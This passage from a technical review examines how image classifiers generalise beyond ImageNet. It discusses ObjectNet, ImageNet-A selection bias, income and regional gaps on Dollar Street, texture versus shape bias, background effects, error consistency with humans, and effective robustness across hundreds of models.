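| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 400 million pictures with text | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| EVA 18B | pictures with text | 82.2 | 83.8 |
| MoE-ViE-H | 3.5 billion pictures with text | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | pictures with text | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| PE-Core G | pictures with text, then video | 88.2 | 85.4 |

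CLIP has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as ResNet-50 and twice its accuracy on ObjectNet. Network size and design don't explain all of this difference. Taesiri and colleagues tested a version of ViT-B/32, a fairly small network design, that was trained on ImageNet, and it scored 75.8% on ImageNet and 30.9% on ObjectNet. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same design on web pictures with text, it scored lower on ImageNet, at 67.5%, but higher on ObjectNet, at 50.6%. The training data appears to have mattered more than changes to network design, which Barbu and colleagues had expected to produce the next large improvement.

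PE-Core's 88.2% is the highest of these scores. PE-Core and SigLIP 2 also had the best averages in *IronViT* (2026), which compared models on ImageNet and four of its variants but not on ObjectNet.

The newest models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the household photographs aren't necessarily easier to classify. The chance level Taesiri and colleagues give for ObjectNet corresponds to a choice among 113 names, while ImageNet has 1,000, including many dog breeds. Test settings also affect the scores. Taesiri's team measured ResNet-50 at 36%, while the larger ResNet-152 got 29% in the original test, and they measured CLIP at 66% rather than 72%. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little, but the rise from about 30% to 88% is far too large for settings to explain. ObjectNet's pictures have been online since 2019, so some may have entered web-scale training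 sets.

### ImageNet-A and selection by failure

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of ordinary photographs that a classifier gets wrong. The team chose 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that confusing them would be a serious error, and downloaded pictures from Flickr, iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of every picture, and deleted the picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear and picked clear images by hand from those that remained.

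Hendrycks and colleagues began with 81,413 dragonfly pictures for ImageNet-A. The filter reduced these to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452, and the final selection left 80. ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures in total. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of them correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would score about 90% on the set.

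DenseNet-121's failure shows that different networks share weaknesses. For example, they tend to label a picture "hummingbird" whenever it contains a hummingbird feeder. But the fall from 90% to 2% doesn't measure how much accuracy a user would lose, because the set leaves out nearly all the pictures that networks get right. The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures because ResNet-50 classified them well enough.

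Selection by failure also distorts comparisons between models. If $R$ is the classifier used for filtering and $M$ is another one, the test roughly measures

$$P(M \text{ is right} \mid R \text{ is wrong}),$$

which depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose that two classifiers each get 9,000 of 10,000 pictures right and that 600 of their 1,000 errors are on the same pictures. On a test made from the first one's errors, the first scores 0% and the second 40%. On a test made from the second one's errors, the scores are reversed, although the two are equally accurate.

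Taesiri and colleagues' results show the distortion. ResNet-50 gets 0.2% of ImageNet-A right and AlexNet 1.8%, although ResNet-50 is 20 points more accurate on ImageNet. Enlarging the pictures and cropping to the centre raises ResNet-50's accuracy to 14.6%, so some of the chosen failures depended on the exact framing. Models designed and trained differently from ResNet-50 have an advantage on this test because they are less likely to repeat its errors. This may account for part of CLIP's 77%, but there is little reason for such doubt about a score near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues' MoE-ViE-H reaches 93.2%, above the estimate for the graduate students.

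ObjectNet largely avoids this selection bias because its pictures were not chosen using a classifier. The eight volunteers in the Plymouth study introduced the opposite bias by selecting pictures that people classify correctly.

### Household photographs by income and region

ObjectNet randomises an object's orientation, but it doesn't ensure variety in the objects themselves. Soap may be a pump bottle in one home and an unwrapped bar in another. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested recognition systems on such differences with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each household's income. The test covered 117 classes and included five commercial services, from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and one publicly available network. Human annotators judged whether any of a system's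 first five answers fitted the label.

All six systems did worse on poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 points lower for households with incomes under $50 a month than for those with over $3,500, and 15 to 20 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. Several services labeled a bar of soap in Nepal as food. DeVries and colleagues point to two causes. The training data has few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and it is collected through searches that start from English words. A Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi returns very different pictures from the same search in English.

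Some of the gap comes from labels that name an object's function. In Dollar Street, "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps things cool, and *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A system that answers "mat" has identified the object correctly but is marked wrong. Such labels make the gap a poor measure of visual recognition, though an app that made this error would still fail to find the bed for a person who asked.

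Richards and colleagues checked whether general progress had reduced the gap between regions. Across 98 models, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy went with 1.46 more points on ObjectNet but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. This comparison exaggerates the trend somewhat, because a model with low accuracy in both regions can't have a large gap. The gap already averaged 14.5 points for ResNets, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, another collection of household photographs from around the world, the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and better ImageNet scores did not predict smaller gaps.

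More recent models show a similar pattern. *STAMP* (2026), which tests a method for predicting accuracy on new data, reports that as models improve, their accuracy on Dollar Street rises for all income groups, but more for richer households. More representative data seems to help. When Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model on such data, the regional gap shrank by more than two-thirds on both collections.

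## Experiments that alter texture, background and image quality

A classifier's lower score on new photographs doesn't show which difference from the old pictures caused the drop. ObjectNet's photographs deliberately vary background, rotation and viewpoint, but clutter may still explain a good part of the drop. To find out which cues a classifier uses, researchers edit pictures it already classifies correctly. They change an object's texture, paste the object onto another background or add noise, and try to leave everything else unchanged. Such pictures are rare outside laboratories, so the resulting drops in accuracy are evidence of what causes errors but don't predict how accurate a classifier will be in real use.

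### Cue-conflict images

Most ImageNet classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across a picture and combine the results over many layers. Many researchers believed that the early layers respond to edges and later layers assemble the edges into parts, such as wheels, and then into whole shapes, such as cars. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this view with cue-conflict images, in which the shape belongs to one class and the texture to another.

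The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures. The textures were patches of skin or fur or, for man-made things, many copies of the object side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so that a failure to recognise one cue would not explain a network's later choice of the other.

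The team then made 1,280 images with style transfer, which combines an object with a texture. To combine a cat with elephant skin, a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step, based on the responses in the inner layers of a neural network. It brings the responses at each position closer to those for a photograph of a cat, which preserves the cat's contours. It also brings the overall mix of responses, regardless of position, closer to the mix for elephant skin. The result is a cat's outline filled with grey, wrinkled skin.

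Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People's shape bias was 95.9%. The networks mostly classified the images by texture, with a shape bias of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

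The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) ran a similar test in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. ResNet-50's answer matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, but its answer matched neither cue on the remaining 40% of the images.

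Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks used texture because they needed little else to classify ImageNet images. They cite networks called BagNets, which combine evidence from small patches without using the patches' arrangement. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reaches 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. To make texture useless for classification, the team rendered every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. On this set, the same BagNet design, trained afresh, reached only 10.0%, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

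A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It also transferred fairly well to ordinary photographs, with a top-5 accuracy of 82.6%, while the standard ResNet-50 scored only 16.4% on the repainted pictures. Training on both sets and then again on ordinary photographs gave a top-1 accuracy of 76.7%, slightly above the standard network's 76.1%. A network of the same design can therefore learn to classify by shape, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias came from the training data.

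### The effect of cropping, colour changes and scale

Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause in how networks are trained. Each time researchers show a network a picture during training, they usually cut out a random part, which may cover as little as 8% of the picture, and enlarge it to full size. A crop from a photo of a dog may contain plenty of fur but not the dog's outline. When the team trained ResNet-50 on the centre of each picture instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Randomly changing the colours and adding blur and noise raised it further, presumably because these changes make surface detail less reliable.

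The table shows how training affects ResNet-50's shape bias and its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, both in per cent. The last row is from Geirhos and colleagues, and the others are from Hermann and colleagues.

| Training pictures | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops (standard) | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Centre crops | 28.4 | 70.7 |
| Random crops with colour changes, blur and noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
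| The same, with crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| The same, with more frequent changes and longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 |
| Repainted pictures only | 81 | 60.2 |

Higher shape bias tends to accompany lower ImageNet accuracy in these experiments, which suggests that texture helps to classify ImageNet's photographs. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds with similar outlines.

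Hermann and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on figures that psychologists use, large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so nothing in their design prevents them from learning shape. The later layers of a trained network also contained more information about shape than its answers reflected. These results narrow the original conclusion, because much of the bias depends on how researchers prepare the training pictures, and a network that answers "elephant" may still have encoded the cat's outline.

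The largest networks later came much closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer, a design that divides the picture into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. Google's researchers had trained it on about four billion images before adapting it to ImageNet. The result shows that not all image classifiers favor texture, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from size, design or data.

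*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested vision-language models, which answer in words, on cue-conflict images. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first chatbot to accept images, had one of the lowest shape biases in the study. Larger language models did not consistently have a higher shape bias.

### The objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test itself pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. They point to three faults:

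- The texture pictures contain more than texture. A chair "texture" made from many chairs also carries colours and pieces of chair outlines into the combined image.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills the whole image while the shape occupies part of it. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all positions.
- People answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have steered unsure participants towards shape.

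An earlier experiment supports the second point. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) made the background of each cue-conflict image white, then gradually restored its texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount restored. It also rose with the size of the object, because an object's surface area grows faster than the length of its outline.

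Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, instead of making cues conflict, and measured how much accuracy was left. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the form of a wheel or an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and a dozen networks classified the resulting pictures into 16 categories. People again saw each picture for a fifth of a second, but this time they chose from written names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

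| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when image tiles were shuffled, even though shuffling keeps the texture intact. This suggests that the model does not recognise objects mainly by texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends chiefly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence.

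The title of their paper overstates these results. When texture was reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%, so the network still depended on texture far more than people did. The comparison between cues is also uneven, because by the team's measures the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The team acknowledges that shuffling also adds hard edges between tiles, which ordinary photographs don't contain.

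The disagreement is partly about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted it with the global shape of the object, so they counted a wall of bottles as a texture while accepting that it contains local shapes. Burgert and colleagues count the form of each bottle as shape. In both experiments, standard networks depended heavily on small details.

The experiments also measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that cue conflict measures whether shape or texture dominates when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. Similarly, showing someone a film of a friend dubbed with another person's voice would reveal whether they rely more on face or voice, but not whether they could recognise the friend without one of them. The 2018 result therefore still holds for standard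 ImageNet networks on conflicting images, but it is poor evidence that they recognise ordinary photographs without using shape.

### Objects on other backgrounds

An object's surroundings can also reveal its class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much they reveal. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, so random guessing gives 11% accuracy. In each picture, they located the object using the box that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around it, then used a standard program to find its outline inside the box.

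Researchers made background-only pictures by removing everything inside the box around the object and filling the hole with copies of a strip from the surrounding scene. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50% of these pictures correctly, so backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the class. Ordinary ImageNet networks, trained on whole pictures, got only 12 to 21% right, so they use much less of this information than is available.

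A second set of pictures measured whether backgrounds mislead networks when the object is present. Xiao and colleagues pasted each cut-out object onto a background from the same class, or onto one from a class chosen at random. The first version serves as a control, because cutting and pasting leaves ragged edges that may cause errors on their own. For ResNet-50 this control turned out to be important:

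| Picture | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% |
| Object on another background of the same class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% |

ResNet-50 is 20 points less accurate on objects in random scenes than on the original pictures. It already loses 14 of those points when the object is moved to a suitable scene from another photograph, so only the remaining 6 come from a misleading background. Across the ImageNet networks, misleading backgrounds reduced accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

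Classifiers did much worse than their average on the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, since an object counts even if only one of the candidate backgrounds misled the classifier. In general, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at guessing from backgrounds alone and also less easily misled by wrong ones.

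Training can further reduce the dependence on backgrounds. A network trained only on objects against random backgrounds was 17 points more accurate on such pictures than one trained on the originals, and its accuracy on backgrounds alone was only 15%. However, it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background usually helps to identify the object.

### CounterAnimal and graded mismatches

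Vision-language models such as CLIP learned from different pictures than ImageNet networks did, so different backgrounds might mislead them. To test this, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, described in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand and compared one CLIP model's accuracy across backgrounds. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The team kept 45 kinds of animal for which the background changed accuracy by more than five percentage points, with about 7,200 photographs on easy backgrounds and 5,900 on hard ones.

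The accuracy of the model used for the selection fell from 67.1% to 36.9% between the two groups. This drop is partly a result of the selection, much like ResNet-50's near-zero score on ImageNet-A. But other CLIP models also lost accuracy. OpenAI's larger version fell from 85.4% to 70.3%, and versions trained on carefully filtered data lost about ten points. Larger models generally lost less, but more training data alone did not consistently help.

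Networks trained on ImageNet lost 8 to 20 points on the same photographs, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these networks are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP models are. This ranking is unreliable, as are rankings on ImageNet-A, because selecting images with one model puts similar models at a disadvantage.

The background's share of the drop is also uncertain, because photographs of bears on grass may differ from those of bears on snow in pose, distance and lighting. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) blocked groups of patches inside a CLIP model and recorded how its answer changed. They attributed a wrong answer to the background if the patches that mattered most for it lay outside the animal. The model got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, and the background accounted for 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors. By this count,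 the background explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method may miss indirect effects. Even when a model relies mainly on the animal, the habitat can determine which of two similar species it predicts. In the same study, Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of scene. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with drops of over 50 points for some classes and almost none for others. But they had no control like Xiao and colleagues' same-class backgrounds, so the editing itself may have caused some of the loss.

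*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports another check, which removed the backgrounds from the CounterAnimal photographs. The accuracy gaps between the easy and hard groups stayed nearly the same for two strong CLIP models, at about 10 and 6 points. For these models, at least, something about the animals themselves must make the hard group harder.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, avoided a simple division into suitable and unsuitable backgrounds. They removed the object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, let a program fill the hole, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. For each combination they calculated how far the new object's class is from the class that the scene originally showed. The distance comes from the final layer of a classifier, which holds a list of numbers $u_i$ for each class $i$:

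$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert u_j \rVert}.$$

Classes that a classifier treats as alike, such as two kinds of bird, have a small distance between them. The team put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

All 35 models tested, including CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew. Top-1 accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant combinations. Ragged edges can't easily explain the trend, since every picture in this comparison contains a pasted object, and the trend persisted when the team allowed for the object's size and position. With only the background to go on, six representative models still identified the exact class, out of 1,000, on an average of 13% of pictures.

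The steady decline depends on how one measures distance. The curves looked different when Bersch and colleagues instead used WordNet's tree of concepts or the similarity of class names. The trend also did not hold for every scene. Natural scenes such as woods or water usually caused more errors as the mismatch grew, but accuracy rose with some scenes, more often man-made ones.

Some errors occurred even though the model had detected the object. Bersch and colleagues found that a vision transformer sometimes gave the wrong final answer when many image patches indicated the right class. A simple rule that gave these patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop it. Making better use of the object evidence a model already has might therefore correct part of the problem.

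### Noise, blur and different errors

In practice, photographs are often grainy, blurred or dark. Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on pictures with noise, low contrast, missing fine or coarse detail, and other distortions. The standard ResNet-50 lost accuracy much faster than people as the distortions grew stronger. The version trained on repainted pictures came close to people on most of the distortions, although it had not been trained on any of them. The exception was blur, on which it did worse than the standard network.

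The gain was notable because Geirhos's group had found in earlier trials that training on one distortion usually does little to help with others. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gain to the network relying more on shape, which noise and rain disturb less than texture. Later work weakens that explanation. Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that repainting the training pictures can improve robustness independently of shape bias, and that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

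ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019, made such tests routine. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation pictures at five strengths. The vision transformer with 22 billion parameters averages 83.7% accuracy on it, compared with 70.1% for a much smaller transformer. People once handled such damage clearly better than machines did, but it has become a much smaller problem for the largest models.

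*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), a larger comparison led by Geirhos, showed that the best models had caught up with people's accuracy on most kinds of distorted picture but still made errors on different pictures than people did. The trial with distorted pictures in *LAION-C* has since confirmed the finding about accuracy for newer models.

To compare errors, one has to allow for chance. Two observers who each get 90% of the pictures right, with errors that have nothing to do with each other, will both be right on 81% of them and both be wrong on 1%. They agree 82% of the time without any similarity in how they see. Error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), is the agreement beyond this level:

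$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If six of the two observers' ten errors per hundred pictures coincide, they agree on 92%, and $\kappa = (0.92 - 0.82)/0.18 \approx 0.56$. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance produces, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

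Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, applied this measure to current models. They used 80 of the black silhouettes from the 2018 texture study and the answers of the ten people who had classified them. The silhouettes contain no texture, and in 2018 networks were much worse than people at classifying them. Of the 45 models tested in 2026, 34 were more accurate than the people. Only four of those 34, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, matched the error consistency that people have with each other. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human level.

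Most accurate models thus still err somewhat differently from people, but 78% is a large overlap. The measurement is also rough, since very accurate models make only a handful of errors on 80 pictures. The people saw each silhouette for a fifth of a second and answered in a hurry, while the models had no such limit. The result is better evidence that today's models can recognise an object from its outline than that they do better than a person who looks carefully.

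When people and models check each other's work, a second opinion adds little if both fail on the same pictures. A model whose errors differ from a person's can catch the person's mistakes, but it may also fail on pictures that the person would never think to check.

### Shortcuts and the objection that they are valid cues

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but not elsewhere. Shortcut learning is the tendency to learn such cues during training. It can happen without any flaw in the procedure, because training favours any cue that reduces error on the training images. Wang and colleagues proved that it happens in a simplified version of CLIP with one feature for the object and one for the background. If the background nearly always matches the caption, and is prominent and less variable than the object, the model learns to use it and then makes many errors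 when the background and caption don't match.

"Shortcut" can seem the wrong word for some of the patterns a classifier uses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks often use patterns that are real and predictive, and that look wrong only because people can't see them. They changed photographs too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that a network classified a dog, for example, as a cat. They labelled the altered dogs as cats and trained a new network only on pictures mislabelled in this way. The new network classified unaltered test photographs far better than chance, so it must have learned from patterns that people can't see and that also occur in genuine pictures of cats.

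Relying on texture or background can also be reasonable. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use the surroundings too, especially when an object is blurred. In some fields texture is the right cue. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing the texture reduced accuracy much more for a ResNet-50 trained on aerial photographs than for networks trained on everyday pictures, which makes sense because the aerial classifier has to tell farmland from housing.

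The objection is right that a difference from human vision is not in itself an error, but whether a cue is a shortcut depends on where it works. Suppose a classifier has to tell polar bears from brown bears. In its training pictures, snow in the background gives the right answer 95% of the time, while the animal's fur, which is often hard to see, gives it 90% of the time. A classifier that can use only one cue does better with snow. In a zoo where all the bears live on grass, the snow cue is no better than a coin toss, while the fur still gives the right answer 90% of the time. Snow is therefore a shortcut with respect to the zoo, even though it was a valid predictor in the training pictures. A pattern invisible to people would not be a shortcut if it kept working everywhere they used the classifier.

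A cue that works on test images from the same source as the training data may still fail on images from elsewhere. Some cues are invisible to people, who therefore can't judge by inspecting the images whether those cues will keep working. Even visible cues can go unnoticed until the setting changes, as happened with markings on hospital X-rays and the scenery around wildlife cameras.

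## Comparisons across hundreds of models

Anyone who chooses a classifier by its ImageNet score assumes that the score predicts something about other pictures. That can mean three things:

- Scores carry over: a classifier with 80% accuracy on ImageNet also gets about 80% elsewhere.
- Rankings carry over: the better of two classifiers on ImageNet is also the better one elsewhere.
- Gains carry over: a classifier that leads by ten points on ImageNet leads by about as much elsewhere.

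For most classifiers, the drops in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet already refute the claim about scores. To test the claims about rankings and gains, researchers ran many classifiers on the same sets of images.

### Image difficulty and classifier skill

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a linear relationship can arise between classifiers' accuracy on the old photographs and their accuracy on the new ones. They stressed that the model is an illustration, not the true explanation.

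In this model, every image has a difficulty $\tau$ and every classifier has a skill $s$. The classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) that lies below $x$. The probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill exceeds difficulty by 1.

Suppose the difficulties in a test set are themselves normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The classifier is right whenever a standard normal random number $\varepsilon$ falls below $s-\tau$, which is the same as $\tau+\varepsilon < s$. The sum $\tau+\varepsilon$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, so the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is

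$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, turns an accuracy back into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be one classifier's transformed accuracies on two test sets. Both depend on the same skill $s$. Solving the first equation for $s$ and inserting the result into the second gives

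$$z_2 = u\,z_1 + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

The constants $u$ and $v$ depend only on the test sets, so all classifiers fall on the same line.

Suppose the difficulties have variance 1 in both sets, and the mean difficulty is 0.5 higher in the second. Then $u = 1$ and $v = -0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.354$. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the first set has $z_1 = 0.842$ and $z_2 = 0.488$, which gives 69% accuracy on the second. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the first set has $z_1 = 1.282$ and $z_2 = 0.928$, which gives 82%. The weaker classifier loses 11 points and the stronger one 8, even though $z$ falls by the same amount for both. The stronger classifier's lead grows from 10 points to between 13 and 14.

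A smaller drop is therefore no evidence that a classifier copes better with new pictures. It may simply be more accurate in general.

The model assumes that the same pictures are hard for every classifier. The five people in the 2020 trial don't fit this assumption, because their accuracy held steady on ImageNetV2. A system that has trouble with different pictures could lie anywhere relative to the line.

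### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the line into a yardstick. They fitted it to 78 standard ImageNet networks and used it to predict how accurate a network should be on a second test set, given its ImageNet accuracy. If $\beta$ is this prediction, the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is

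$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is its accuracy on the original test and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Their example compares a classifier that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test. But on the line from the worked example, the expected accuracies are 69% and 82%, so the first classifier has an effective robustness of about +6 points and the second of about −6.

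For example, the line predicts that a network as accurate as EfficientNet-L2, which Google trained with 300 million extra images, will lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

A classifier can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Suppose we replace half of the 80% classifier's answers with random guesses. Its accuracy falls to about 40% on the first set and 34% on the second. The line predicts 27% on the second set for a classifier that gets 40% on the first, so effective robustness rises to +7 points even though the classifier is much less accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test when researchers add a technique to an existing model. A useful technique should raise both effective and relative robustness.

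### What moved models off the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The makers of 86 of these models had tried to make them robust, for example by training them on distorted pictures or on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a network. Another 30 models were trained on much more data than ImageNet provides.

The line fitted the standard models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and nearly as well on ObjectNet (0.95). Most robustness techniques left models on or near the line. Extra training data helped slightly and inconsistently. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had up to 1.5 points. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures as EfficientNet-L2 had −0.2 points.

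These results limit what one can conclude from tests on altered images. Across the nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to noise, blur and similar damage, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A technique that protects a classifier against fog effects may not help it on ordinary new photographs.

Two exceptions show that the type of shift matters. Adversarial training made predictions steadier across neighbouring video frames, exceeding the line's prediction by 6.7 points on one set, but ResNet-50 networks trained this way were still 8.5 points less accurate on that set than ordinary ones. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the best combination of training distortions gave 11.2 points of effective robustness, and extra data gave up to 29.1.

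Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison beyond ImageNet in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to vision transformers, and compared each model's probit-transformed accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar data that a straight line accounts for.

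| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another replication | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite photographs, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Computer images of household objects | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

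On CIFAR-10, longer training, different settings and larger random samples of the training images moved a model along the line but not off it. This agrees with what Taori and colleagues found when they cut ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, since a random sample contains the same kinds of pictures as the whole.

An $R^2$ close to 1 is strong evidence that models of very different accuracy keep their ranking on new images. It is much weaker evidence about models with similar accuracy, because the accuracies in such a plot span dozens of percentage points. In the 2019 replication of ImageNet, PNASNet ranked first on the old photographs and NASNet fourth, 0.4 points behind. On the new photographs, NASNet ranked first and PNASNet third, though their accuracies were the same after rounding.

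### Where the line breaks or slopes down

Miller and colleagues found that on some datasets, accuracy on the original test predicts accuracy on new images very poorly. In one task, models judge whether a patch of breast cancer tissue contains a tumour, and the new images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one. Neither averaging ten training runs of each model nor training on ImageNet first removed the variation, but strong random changes to the training images reduced it.

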